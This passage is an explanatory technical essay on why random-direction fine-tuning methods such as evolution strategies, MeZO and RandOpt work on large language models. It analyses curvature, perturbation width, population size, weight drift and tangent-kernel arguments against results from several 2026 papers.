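| Average cost of curvature | ½ε² tr Q | 1/120 of that |

The drop in score grows with the square of the sideways distance, and the copies move 11 times as far as the update. If the average copy scores 10 points below the parent, the noise in the update lowers the score by only about 0.08 points. The update succeeds if its small step along the gradient raises the score by more than that.

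Moving along the weighted average of all 30 directions also works better than moving along the best one. In a separate training run, the researchers used only the best of 30 perturbations at each step, shrunk to the length of a normal update. The model still improved, but more slowly. In the linear case, the best of 30 directions has a component of about 2 along the gradient, so its cosine with the gradient is about 2/√d. The cosine for the weighted average is √(30/d), or about 5.5/√d, so a step of the same length makes almost three times as much progress.

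### Why the perturbations are not smaller

Narrower perturbations should produce better copies, because the performance lost to curvature is proportional to the square of the width. With the width ε reduced from 0.001 to 0.00025 or 0.0001, more copies beat their parent, but training made much less progress.

The reason is that accuracy is jagged. Along a random line through parameter space, the score on 800 Sudoku puzzles jumps up and down over distances much shorter than a perturbation. These jumps act like measurement noise, even though each copy's answers are deterministic. If the jumps have standard deviation σ, the expected gain becomes

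α|g|² / √(|g|² + ½ε² tr(Q²) + σ²/ε²) − α² tr Q/(2n)

A narrow perturbation makes the σ²/ε² term large, because the jumps obscure the slope. Widening the perturbation reduces this term but increases the tr(Q²) term, because random differences in curvature then obscure the slope. The best width satisfies ε⁴ = 2σ²/tr(Q²). This is the same trade-off as in Kiefer and Wolfowitz, except that the curvature term here comes from differences between directions.

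At the best width, the average copy falls below its parent by σ√(p/2), where p is the participation ratio. If the slope contributes little to the spread of the rewards, this equals √p/2 standard deviations of the copies' rewards. With p = 36, the shortfall is three standard deviations, and the chance that all 30 copies are worse than the parent is about 96%. The paradox can therefore arise with curvature in only a few dozen directions. Its occurrence suggests that the width is well chosen, but does not show whether the trace is small compared with the curvature along the gradient.

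### What a plateau at thirty measures

The researchers also tested the formula's prediction about population size. From several checkpoints of the Sudoku run, they calculated 30 independent updates for each population size n and measured how much each update changed the reward. The average improvement rose with n and levelled off at a population of about 30, while the length of the update kept shrinking as 1/√n.

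It is tempting to conclude that only about 30 directions matter. But the population at which the gain levels off also depends on the step size. Without measurement noise, the expected gain is a fraction 1 − n₀/n of its maximum, where

n₀ = α tr Q/(2|g|)

If n₀ = 3, a population of 3 makes no progress on average, a population of 10 makes 70% of the maximum progress, 30 makes 90%, and 100 makes 97%. Halving α halves n₀, so progress levels off at a smaller population.

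The slowdown is set by the ratio tr Q/h, where h is the curvature along the gradient. Calculating this ratio from n₀ requires knowing α as a fraction of |g|/h, the length of the best gradient step. If α is 1% of that length, n₀ = 3 implies a ratio of 600. If it is 10%, the ratio is 60. The experiment did not measure this fraction, so a plateau at 30 is compatible with a wide range of slowdowns. The result does rule out a trace close to d times h, unless the steps were millions of times shorter than the best gradient step.

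The ratio of damage to progress depends only on α/n. As with averaged directions in general, a larger population therefore reduces the number of steps needed but not the total number of evaluations, as long as the gradient changes little between steps.

### A random walk through parameter space

In a high-dimensional space, noise thousands of times larger than the signal should be detectable in the weights. To look for it, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*) trained Qwen3-4B successively on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes/no reading questions. They ran evolution strategies for 100 steps per task with n = 30, α = 0.00075 and ε = 0.0015, and compared the result with GRPO.

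If successive steps are independent, their squared lengths add up. Each step has a squared length of about α²d/n, so after T steps the distance from the starting weights should be

√(α²dT/n)

For d = 4 × 10⁹ and T = 100, α² is 5.625 × 10⁻⁷, the product α²dT is 225,000, and dividing by 30 gives 7,500. The square root is 86.6, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28. The formula works equally well for the rest of the run:

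| Steps | Predicted distance | Measured distance | GRPO's distance | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 | 87 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 | 107 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 | 91 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 | 94 |

Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did but reached similar accuracy on each task. The two updates were almost perpendicular. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the two final models in different proportions, accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the two models' accuracies, so no region of high loss separates them.

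The close fit is weaker evidence of flatness than it looks. Standardising the rewards fixes the length of each step at about α√(d/n), whatever the rewards are, so even random numbers in their place would produce the value in the first row. The later rows also show that the steps do not undo one another. Curvature would pull the parameters back and shorten the distance travelled, but only slightly at these step sizes. If all 4 billion directions had curvature 1 and the copies' rewards had a standard deviation of 0.02, the distance after 400 steps would be only about 1% shorter. Yet the same curvature would lower each copy's reward by ½ε²d = 4,500, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

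The stronger evidence is that the perturbed copies still solve problems. If they lose less than 1 in reward on average, the trace is below 2/ε², or about 890,000, so the average curvature is less than 0.0003 per direction. This estimate is rough because it treats the reward as quadratic over the width of a perturbation.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did, but most of that movement did not help on the trained task. Resetting the small changes to zero left accuracy about the same until only a small share of the changed weights remained.

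### What the drift costs

Directions that are flat for one task may not be flat for other tasks. Hoy and colleagues tested this with two benchmarks not used in training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

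The cumulative losses on MMLU after each task were 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7 points. On a quadratic function, random drift causes a loss proportional to the number of steps, which would give roughly 0.9, 1.9, 2.8 and 3.7. Four values from one sequence of tasks cannot confirm the rule, and each task also changes the model in its own way.

Accuracy on earlier tasks also fell with evolution strategies. Over three runs, average accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% just after training on it to 64.9% after training on the other three tasks, though the final results varied widely between runs. With GRPO, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run on Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with evolution strategies and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO. Training for 300 steps per task instead of 100 gave better results on each new task but clearly worse results on earlier ones.

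Immanuel Abdi and colleagues reported in early 2026 that evolution strategies cause catastrophic forgetting, and blamed the large changes to the weights. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* disputes this, arguing that overfitting could explain their results because they used a small training set, one model, one training task and one held-out benchmark. In its own experiments, models trained with evolution strategies on GSM8K kept most of their abilities on five other tasks, and did better on them than models trained with GRPO when given 32 attempts at each problem.

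The two sets of results can be reconciled. The experiments that found little forgetting trained each model on a single dataset. Hoy and colleagues also found no difference on MMLU after one task, when both methods scored 77.0%. The damage appeared as tasks and steps accumulated, as expected if random drift causes it.

### How small the population can be

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* compared four population sizes on GSM8K. The table shows the smoothed training reward after 300 updates, as a percentage of the maximum.

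| Population size | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| 16 | 49.4 | 83.9 | 90.0 |
| 32 | 52.5 | 84.5 | 90.0 |
| 64 | 52.9 | 84.4 | 90.3 |

With 16 copies, the two larger models came within one point of their results with 64, while the smallest model needed 32. The paper concludes that larger models need smaller populations, the opposite of what the worst-case theory predicts.

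Part of the trend comes from how it is measured. The 3-billion-parameter model had less than 10 points left to gain, so all its results are close together. As a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gap between 16 and 64 copies is 7.5% for the smallest model, 3.3% for the middle one and 3.1% for the largest. The smallest model clearly needs more copies, but the other two are about equal. With 8 copies, the smallest model's reward fell from 47.8 after 100 updates to 44.2 after 300, so the noise lowered the reward more than the signal raised it.

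Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that small populations often fail for a different reason. They started from an apparent contradiction between MeZO, which works with a single mirrored pair per step, and evolution strategies with right-or-wrong rewards, which seemed to need about 30 copies. One difference is that MeZO's loss changes with every perturbation, while the number of correct answers may not. If both copies in a pair solve the same number of problems, the pair provides no information.

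For a batch of B problems, they estimate the probability of such a tie as

1/√(4πB·p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

where p is the model's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' results on the same problem. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with B = 16, p = 0.47 and ρ = 0.42, this gives 0.19, and they measured 0.19. The chance that two pairs both tie is then under 4%. Across three model sizes and four batch sizes, two to five pairs were enough to get at least one informative pair 95% of the time.

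Ties therefore cannot explain why runs with two pairs fail. Cho and Han attribute the failures to standardising the rewards. With two pairs, the standardised weights are always +1 and −1, whether the pairs differ by one problem or by ten. A meaningless difference then moves the model as far as an important one, whereas without standardisation a small difference would produce a small step.

They tested this with two pairs (four copies) per step on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With standardised rewards, accuracy collapsed towards zero on both GSM8K and TREC, a question classification task. With raw rewards, no run collapsed, and every run improved except the smallest model's on GSM8K.

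But removing the standardisation also shortens the steps. A pair that differs by one problem in 16 has a raw difference of 0.06, but a standardised weight of 1. By the signal and noise formula, a step 16 times smaller makes 16 times less progress but loses 256 times less to noise. Cho and Han kept the learning rate fixed, so the standardised runs might also have worked with a much smaller one. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found instead that standardising the rewards improved training. A larger population gives a more reliable estimate of the standard deviation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

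Cho and Han prove that, for rewards that change smoothly with the parameters, population size does not affect the total signal and noise if the total number of pairs is fixed and the learning rate grows in proportion to the population. The proof covers only a region where the reward is nearly linear. The GSM8K runs above give a rough check, since 16 copies for 200 updates and 32 copies for 100 updates use the same total number of copies. The runs with 16 copies did slightly better for the two larger models and slightly worse for the smallest.

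## Explanations that do not rest on low curvature, 2026

Low curvature would explain why random-direction methods are fast, but the evidence for it in large language models is still mostly indirect. Two explanations from 2026 do not depend on low curvature. One is based on how a step changes the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The other is that large pretrained models have so many better models nearby that almost any search will find some.

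### The tangent kernel

A random-direction estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient, but two updates that point in very different directions can change a model's predictions in similar ways. In their 2026 paper on learning dynamics, Li and colleagues therefore compare the predictions after a random step with those after a gradient step.

A classifier or language model computes V outputs for each input, one score per class or token. Each output has its own gradient, a list of d slopes. Let aᵢ be the gradient of output i on some input, and bⱼ the gradient of output j on a training example. A gradient descent step on that training example changes output i on the other input, to first order, by

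−η Σⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ) eⱼ

where eⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to output j. The V × V table of dot products aᵢ·bⱼ is the tangent kernel. It describes how much training on one example changes the prediction on another. For a model with the single output θ·x, the gradient of the output is the input itself, so training on (1, 0) changes the prediction for (1, 1) but not for (0, 1).

If the step uses n random directions z₁, …, zₙ instead of the gradient, each dot product in the formula becomes

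(1/n) Σₚ (zₚ·aᵢ)(zₚ·bⱼ)

This is the dot product of two much shorter lists, each holding a gradient's n components along the random directions instead of its original d numbers.

### Why a few random numbers are enough

For fixed vectors a and b and a random direction z with independent standard normal components, the product (z·a)(z·b) has mean a·b and variance |a|²|b|² + (a·b)². If a and b have length 1, the typical error after averaging over n directions is therefore between √(1/n) and √(2/n), whatever their dimension d. The noise in the gradient estimate is about √d times as long as the gradient, but it is spread over d directions, so only about 1/√d of it lies along any one output gradient.

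The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) extends this to many vectors at once. A random projection needs on the order of (ln m)/ε² dimensions to preserve the lengths and distances among m vectors to within a relative error ε. Dot products can be computed from lengths, because a·b is a quarter of |a + b|² − |a − b|². With the constants in the paper, keeping the dot products of 1,000 unit vectors accurate to 0.1 with 99% probability takes about 7,400 directions, regardless of d.

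Li and colleagues apply the lemma to the output gradients. They show that the changes in log-probability from a random step and from a gradient step differ by at most

√(V log V / n)

times a factor that depends on the learning rate, the size of the output gradients and the slopes of the loss. The number of outputs V has taken the place of the number of parameters. They conclude that random-direction training can follow gradient descent in huge models without any assumption of low effective rank.

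### What the experiments found

The first test used a 29,624-parameter version of LeNet, a small image network, on the ten digit classes of MNIST. Li and colleagues compared the exact 10 × 10 kernel for pairs of images with estimates from 1, 5, 25 and 125 random directions. For similar digits, such as a 4 and a 9, the error at 125 directions was about 0.34 of the size of the kernel. For dissimilar digits, such as a 0 and a 1, the estimated and exact kernels still looked quite different. By the variance formula, the noise depends on the lengths of the gradients, so it is larger relative to the smaller dot products of dissimilar images.

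The second test varied only the number of outputs of a two-layer network, keeping the hidden size and the number of directions (50) fixed. If the output gradients were all perpendicular and equally long, the variance formula would give a relative error of √((V + 1)/n) for training and testing on the same input. The last column shows this value.

| Outputs V | Measured relative error | √((V + 1)/50) |
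|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| 500 | 2.98 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.69 | 4.47 |

The good match supports the claim that output size matters. It also means that with 100 outputs and 50 directions, the noise is already larger than the kernel.

The third test used OPT language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the sentiment task SST-2. Li and colleagues followed the models' predictions on five sentences over 200 steps. At about 50 directions per step, the random-direction runs resembled the gradient descent runs at every model size. This is good evidence against a dependence on d at that setting. With few directions, however, as in MeZO, the largest model's predictions scattered more widely than those of the smaller models.

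The OPT result is also much better than the bound. The experiment kept all 50,272 tokens in the models' vocabulary as outputs. With n = 50, the factor √(V log V/n) is about 104, so the theorem allows large prediction errors.

### One direction per step

For a single direction, the same factor is about 740, and reducing it to 1 would take about 540,000 directions per step. The LeNet measurement gives a lower figure, since the error falls as 1/√n and 0.34 at 125 directions therefore corresponds to about 3.8 at one. With either figure, one random step changes the predictions mostly at random, so a bound on single steps can't explain why MeZO works.

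Averaging over steps might explain why fine-tuning escapes the slowdown. If the kernel hardly changes during fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues assume, then 20,000 steps with one random direction each sample it 20,000 times, and the errors in the predictions largely cancel. But they cancel only if no step does lasting harm, which the derivation does not address. It drops a term proportional to the squared length of the step because the learning rate is small, but how small the learning rate has to be determines the slowdown. At the same learning rate, the squared length of a random step is on average d + 2 times that of a gradient step, where d is the number of parameters, so the dropped term grows with d.

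*Model Evolution Under Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, March 2026) is a related kernel paper with the same gap. It proves that for linear models, the kernel from random directions equals the ordinary kernel on average and stays constant. With squared error, the average predictions then follow the same curve as in gradient descent. The result extends to linearised networks, which are first-order approximations of networks around their starting parameters. In the paper's image tests, the usual random-direction updates still converged more slowly than gradient descent. Matching gradient descent on average does not rule out large noise in individual runs. On the equally curved bowl, for example, the average position also follows gradient descent exactly, yet at gradient descent's learning rate of 1, each random step multiplies the loss by d + 1 on average.

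### The same noise, counted in predictions

Putting the dropped term back shows how close the two accounts are. Suppose the outputs are linear in the parameters and the loss is half the squared error, summed over outputs and averaged over examples. The trace of the Hessian is then the sum of |aᵢ|² over the outputs, averaged over the examples, so total curvature is total sensitivity of the predictions. A random step with learning rate s changes the predictions by amounts whose squares average

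s²|g|² (tr H + 2h)

and half of this is the curvature term of the trace formula. In this case, then, the account based on predictions cannot be an alternative to low curvature.

It can offer a reason for low curvature, though, and I think that is its best use.

In a linear model, each example adds at most V curved directions, where V is the vocabulary size, however many parameters the model has. If the loss depends only on the relative probability of two answer words, as it can in a prompted sentiment task, each example adds just one. The 1,000 training examples in MeZO's OPT runs would then give at most 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues, and so an effective rank of at most 1,000 in a model with 13 billion parameters. Real networks are not linear, so their Hessians have a second part whose rank this argument does not limit.

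The two accounts differ on the effect of vocabulary size. The bound counts all V outputs equally, whereas the curvature of the usual loss for language models weights each output by its probability, so tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens add almost nothing to the trace. Training the same model on the same examples, once with the loss over two answer words and once with the loss over the full vocabulary, would distinguish the two accounts.

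Li and colleagues exclude step-by-step reasoning from their analysis and expect it to need many more directions, because the number of outputs grows with the length of the text. But researchers had already used evolution strategies to train models on such tasks in 2025, with about 30 directions per step. Li and colleagues also expect the approximation to fail in training from scratch, where the kernel changes quickly.

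### Sample, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned their finding about helpful random changes into a method, RandOpt, which has no training steps:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model and add normally distributed noise to all the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. For each new question, collect an answer from all 50 and return the most common one.

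RandOpt samples and scores copies as evolution strategies do, but it keeps the highest-scoring ones as separate models, as *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) points out.

Gan and Isola call the neighbourhood of a pretrained model a thicket when it contains many good models. If good models are this common, the search method hardly matters and the number of parameters is irrelevant. On GSM8K, the share of randomly perturbed copies that scored at least as well as the original rose from 0% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 64% for one with 32 billion. On the Countdown puzzles, it rose from 8% to 60%. In a small experiment on predicting curves, the thicket appeared only after pretraining on several kinds of curve. An untrained network had no useful neighbours, and one pretrained only on straight lines already predicted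 them almost perfectly.

Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, compared RandOpt with GRPO and with a method of their own, which combines 500 scored perturbations into a single update. These are the accuracies on Countdown, in percent:

| Model | Before | Best single copy | 50 copies voting | One combined update | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
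| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.7 | 9.1 | 52.7 | 26.2 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 36.9 | 32.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64.8 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 78.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 10.7 | 63.6 | 42.3 | 10.0 |

Voting performs very well, but it requires 50 answers per question, while a model trained with GRPO gives one. Voting also helps other methods. Gan and Isola found that on OLMo-3-7B, models trained with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies all reached about 79% on Countdown with voting.

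The column for the best single copy is the relevant one for random-direction training, which also ends with a single model. On three of the five models, the best copy was within 2.5 points of the original. Evolution strategies took Qwen2.5-3B from 10.0% to 60.5% with one answer per question. Abundance makes an improving first step easy to find, but a single guess doesn't move the model far enough. By a rough calculation, the best of 5,000 random directions has a component of about 3.7 along the gradient, so at a noise width of 0.001 it moves the model 0.0037 in that direction. An evolution strategies run with the settings of Qiu and colleagues moves 0.0005 per step, or up to 0.25 over 500 steps if the gradient keeps its direction, which is about 70 times as far.

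### Random biases on a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from voting and then asked whether they depended on perturbing the weights. Perturbing a single layer produced much of the gain. So they left the model unchanged and gave each "copy" a random bias, a fixed list of numbers added to the scores of every token in the vocabulary each time the model chooses its next token. One copy might slightly favour "so" and avoid "therefore" in every answer. Selection and voting worked as before.

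The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B. The last two columns are controls. The first is a vote over 50 ordinary random samples from the unchanged model, without selection, and the second is a single model with the average weights of the selected copies.

| Task | Unchanged | Perturbed weights, voting | Random biases, voting | Ordinary samples, voting | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
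| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench (competition maths) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.1 |

The weight perturbations were selected from 5,000 candidates and the biases from only 1,000. With equal numbers of candidates and Gan and Isola's own code, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task combinations, and each was better on three. On strong models, even ordinary sampling came close. Selection mattered more for weak models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 24.9% with ordinary samples, 33.2% with perturbed weights and 40.4% with biases.

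Dufour and colleagues also tested single copies on held-out questions. The best copy gained 11 points on the 200 questions used to select it but only 2.4 on the held-out ones. Luck can account for most of the difference. If a model solves two thirds of all questions, its score on a sample of 200 has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the luckiest of 1,000 such models would score about 11 points too high if their errors were independent. On held-out questions, selected copies averaged 69.7% and random copies 69.4%, compared with 67.7% for the original model.

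They also found that the selected perturbations did not cluster in any direction, but this is weak evidence. Even if selection favoured the gradient as strongly as possible, two selected perturbations of length √d would share a component of only a few units along it, far too small for such a test to detect.

*Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) contains an even simpler sign that selection is often secondary. It matches the size of the noise to the structure of each part of the network. On GSM8K, it used 25 candidates and let all 25 vote, so there was no selection, yet it beat standard RandOpt with 300 candidates.

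The reply is convincing about voting, at least up to 7 billion parameters, the largest size it covers. It does not apply to MeZO or evolution strategies, which produce one model that answers once. Averaging the selected copies gained at most 2 points on these five tasks, but averaging amounts to a single short step, and training takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

One measurement in the reply supports the kernel account, which requires a model's outputs to be close to linear in its weights. Dufour and colleagues predicted the effect of weight noise on a 7-billion-parameter model from the first-order change in the token scores alone. At a noise width of 0.001, which evolution strategies use, this reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which the noise changed the most likely token, so the outputs are close to linear at that width. At 0.004 it reproduced 47.2%. The test compared single tokens after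 fixed text, and small differences can grow when the model writes a whole answer.

### When random search finds a better model

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, explain why some tasks have many better models nearby and others none. They trained 18 language models on 17 tasks by learning one vector per layer and adding it to the model's activations, using the same vectors for every input. This reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a rank-8 LoRA update and 62.0% before training. They conclude that the base model already has the ability, and that fine-tuning mostly puts the model into a state where it uses that ability.

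The push does not have to be precise. Across nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or copying the input, Gröger and colleagues found that the typical trained vector kept at least half of its gain when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its length, or when rotated by up to 50 degrees. They argue that a random change to the weights improves a behaviour when it lands in such a region, so random changes should succeed more often when the region is wide.

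They tried 300 random perturbations per model, kept the best 20 and tested them on new examples. On GSM8K, the search found lasting improvements in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected perturbed copies still helped. For the nine behaviours, the share of model-behaviour pairs with at least one success rose from 0% in the quarter with the narrowest regions to 17% in the quarter with the widest. Width helps, but the search usually failed even in the widest quarter, which is far from a thicket. The widths describe changes to activations, whereas the perturbations change weights, so the link between them is a correlation (0.43 in the models where the search succeeded at all).

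The ability depends on pretraining, and harder tasks need more of it. In OLMo-2-7B, the added vectors raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86% after only 9 billion tokens of pretraining. On science questions and other harder tasks, the trained model did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had been pretrained on 105 billion tokens.

### Abundance and curvature together

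The share of better copies is closely related to the curvature. On a quadratic function, a copy's score equals the original's plus a random amount due to the slope, minus an average loss of ½ε² tr Q, where Q is again minus the Hessian of the reward. If the average loss is 1.4 times the standard deviation of the random part, 8% of the copies are better, and if it is zero, half of them are. The rise from 8% to 60% on Countdown is therefore what we would expect if total curvature fell. Ignoring ties, a share above a half means that noise raises the score on average. Gan and Isola describe the larger models as sitting in a valley of accuracy and the small ones on a peak.

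The linear part of the formula also explains what they call specialisation, where copies that improve on one task often do worse on others. If scores change linearly, the correlation between two tasks' scores across random copies equals the cosine of the angle between the tasks' gradients, so the scores are almost uncorrelated whenever the gradients are nearly perpendicular.

Both accounts can therefore be true at the start of fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning is fast because better copies of the model are abundant, progress should stop when those copies run out. Evolution strategies kept improving a model on Countdown and Sudoku even after almost none of its copies did better than it, which low curvature allows.

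They should also differ on tasks that require knowledge the model lacks. Gröger and colleagues included a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, whose rules a model can learn only from the training examples. Guessing near the pretrained weights is unlikely to produce a particular table, however many guesses are made. A random-direction method could still learn it step by step if the trace stays small. Running MeZO on such a table, with gradient descent for comparison, would show whether its speed depends on pretraining having already put a solution nearby.
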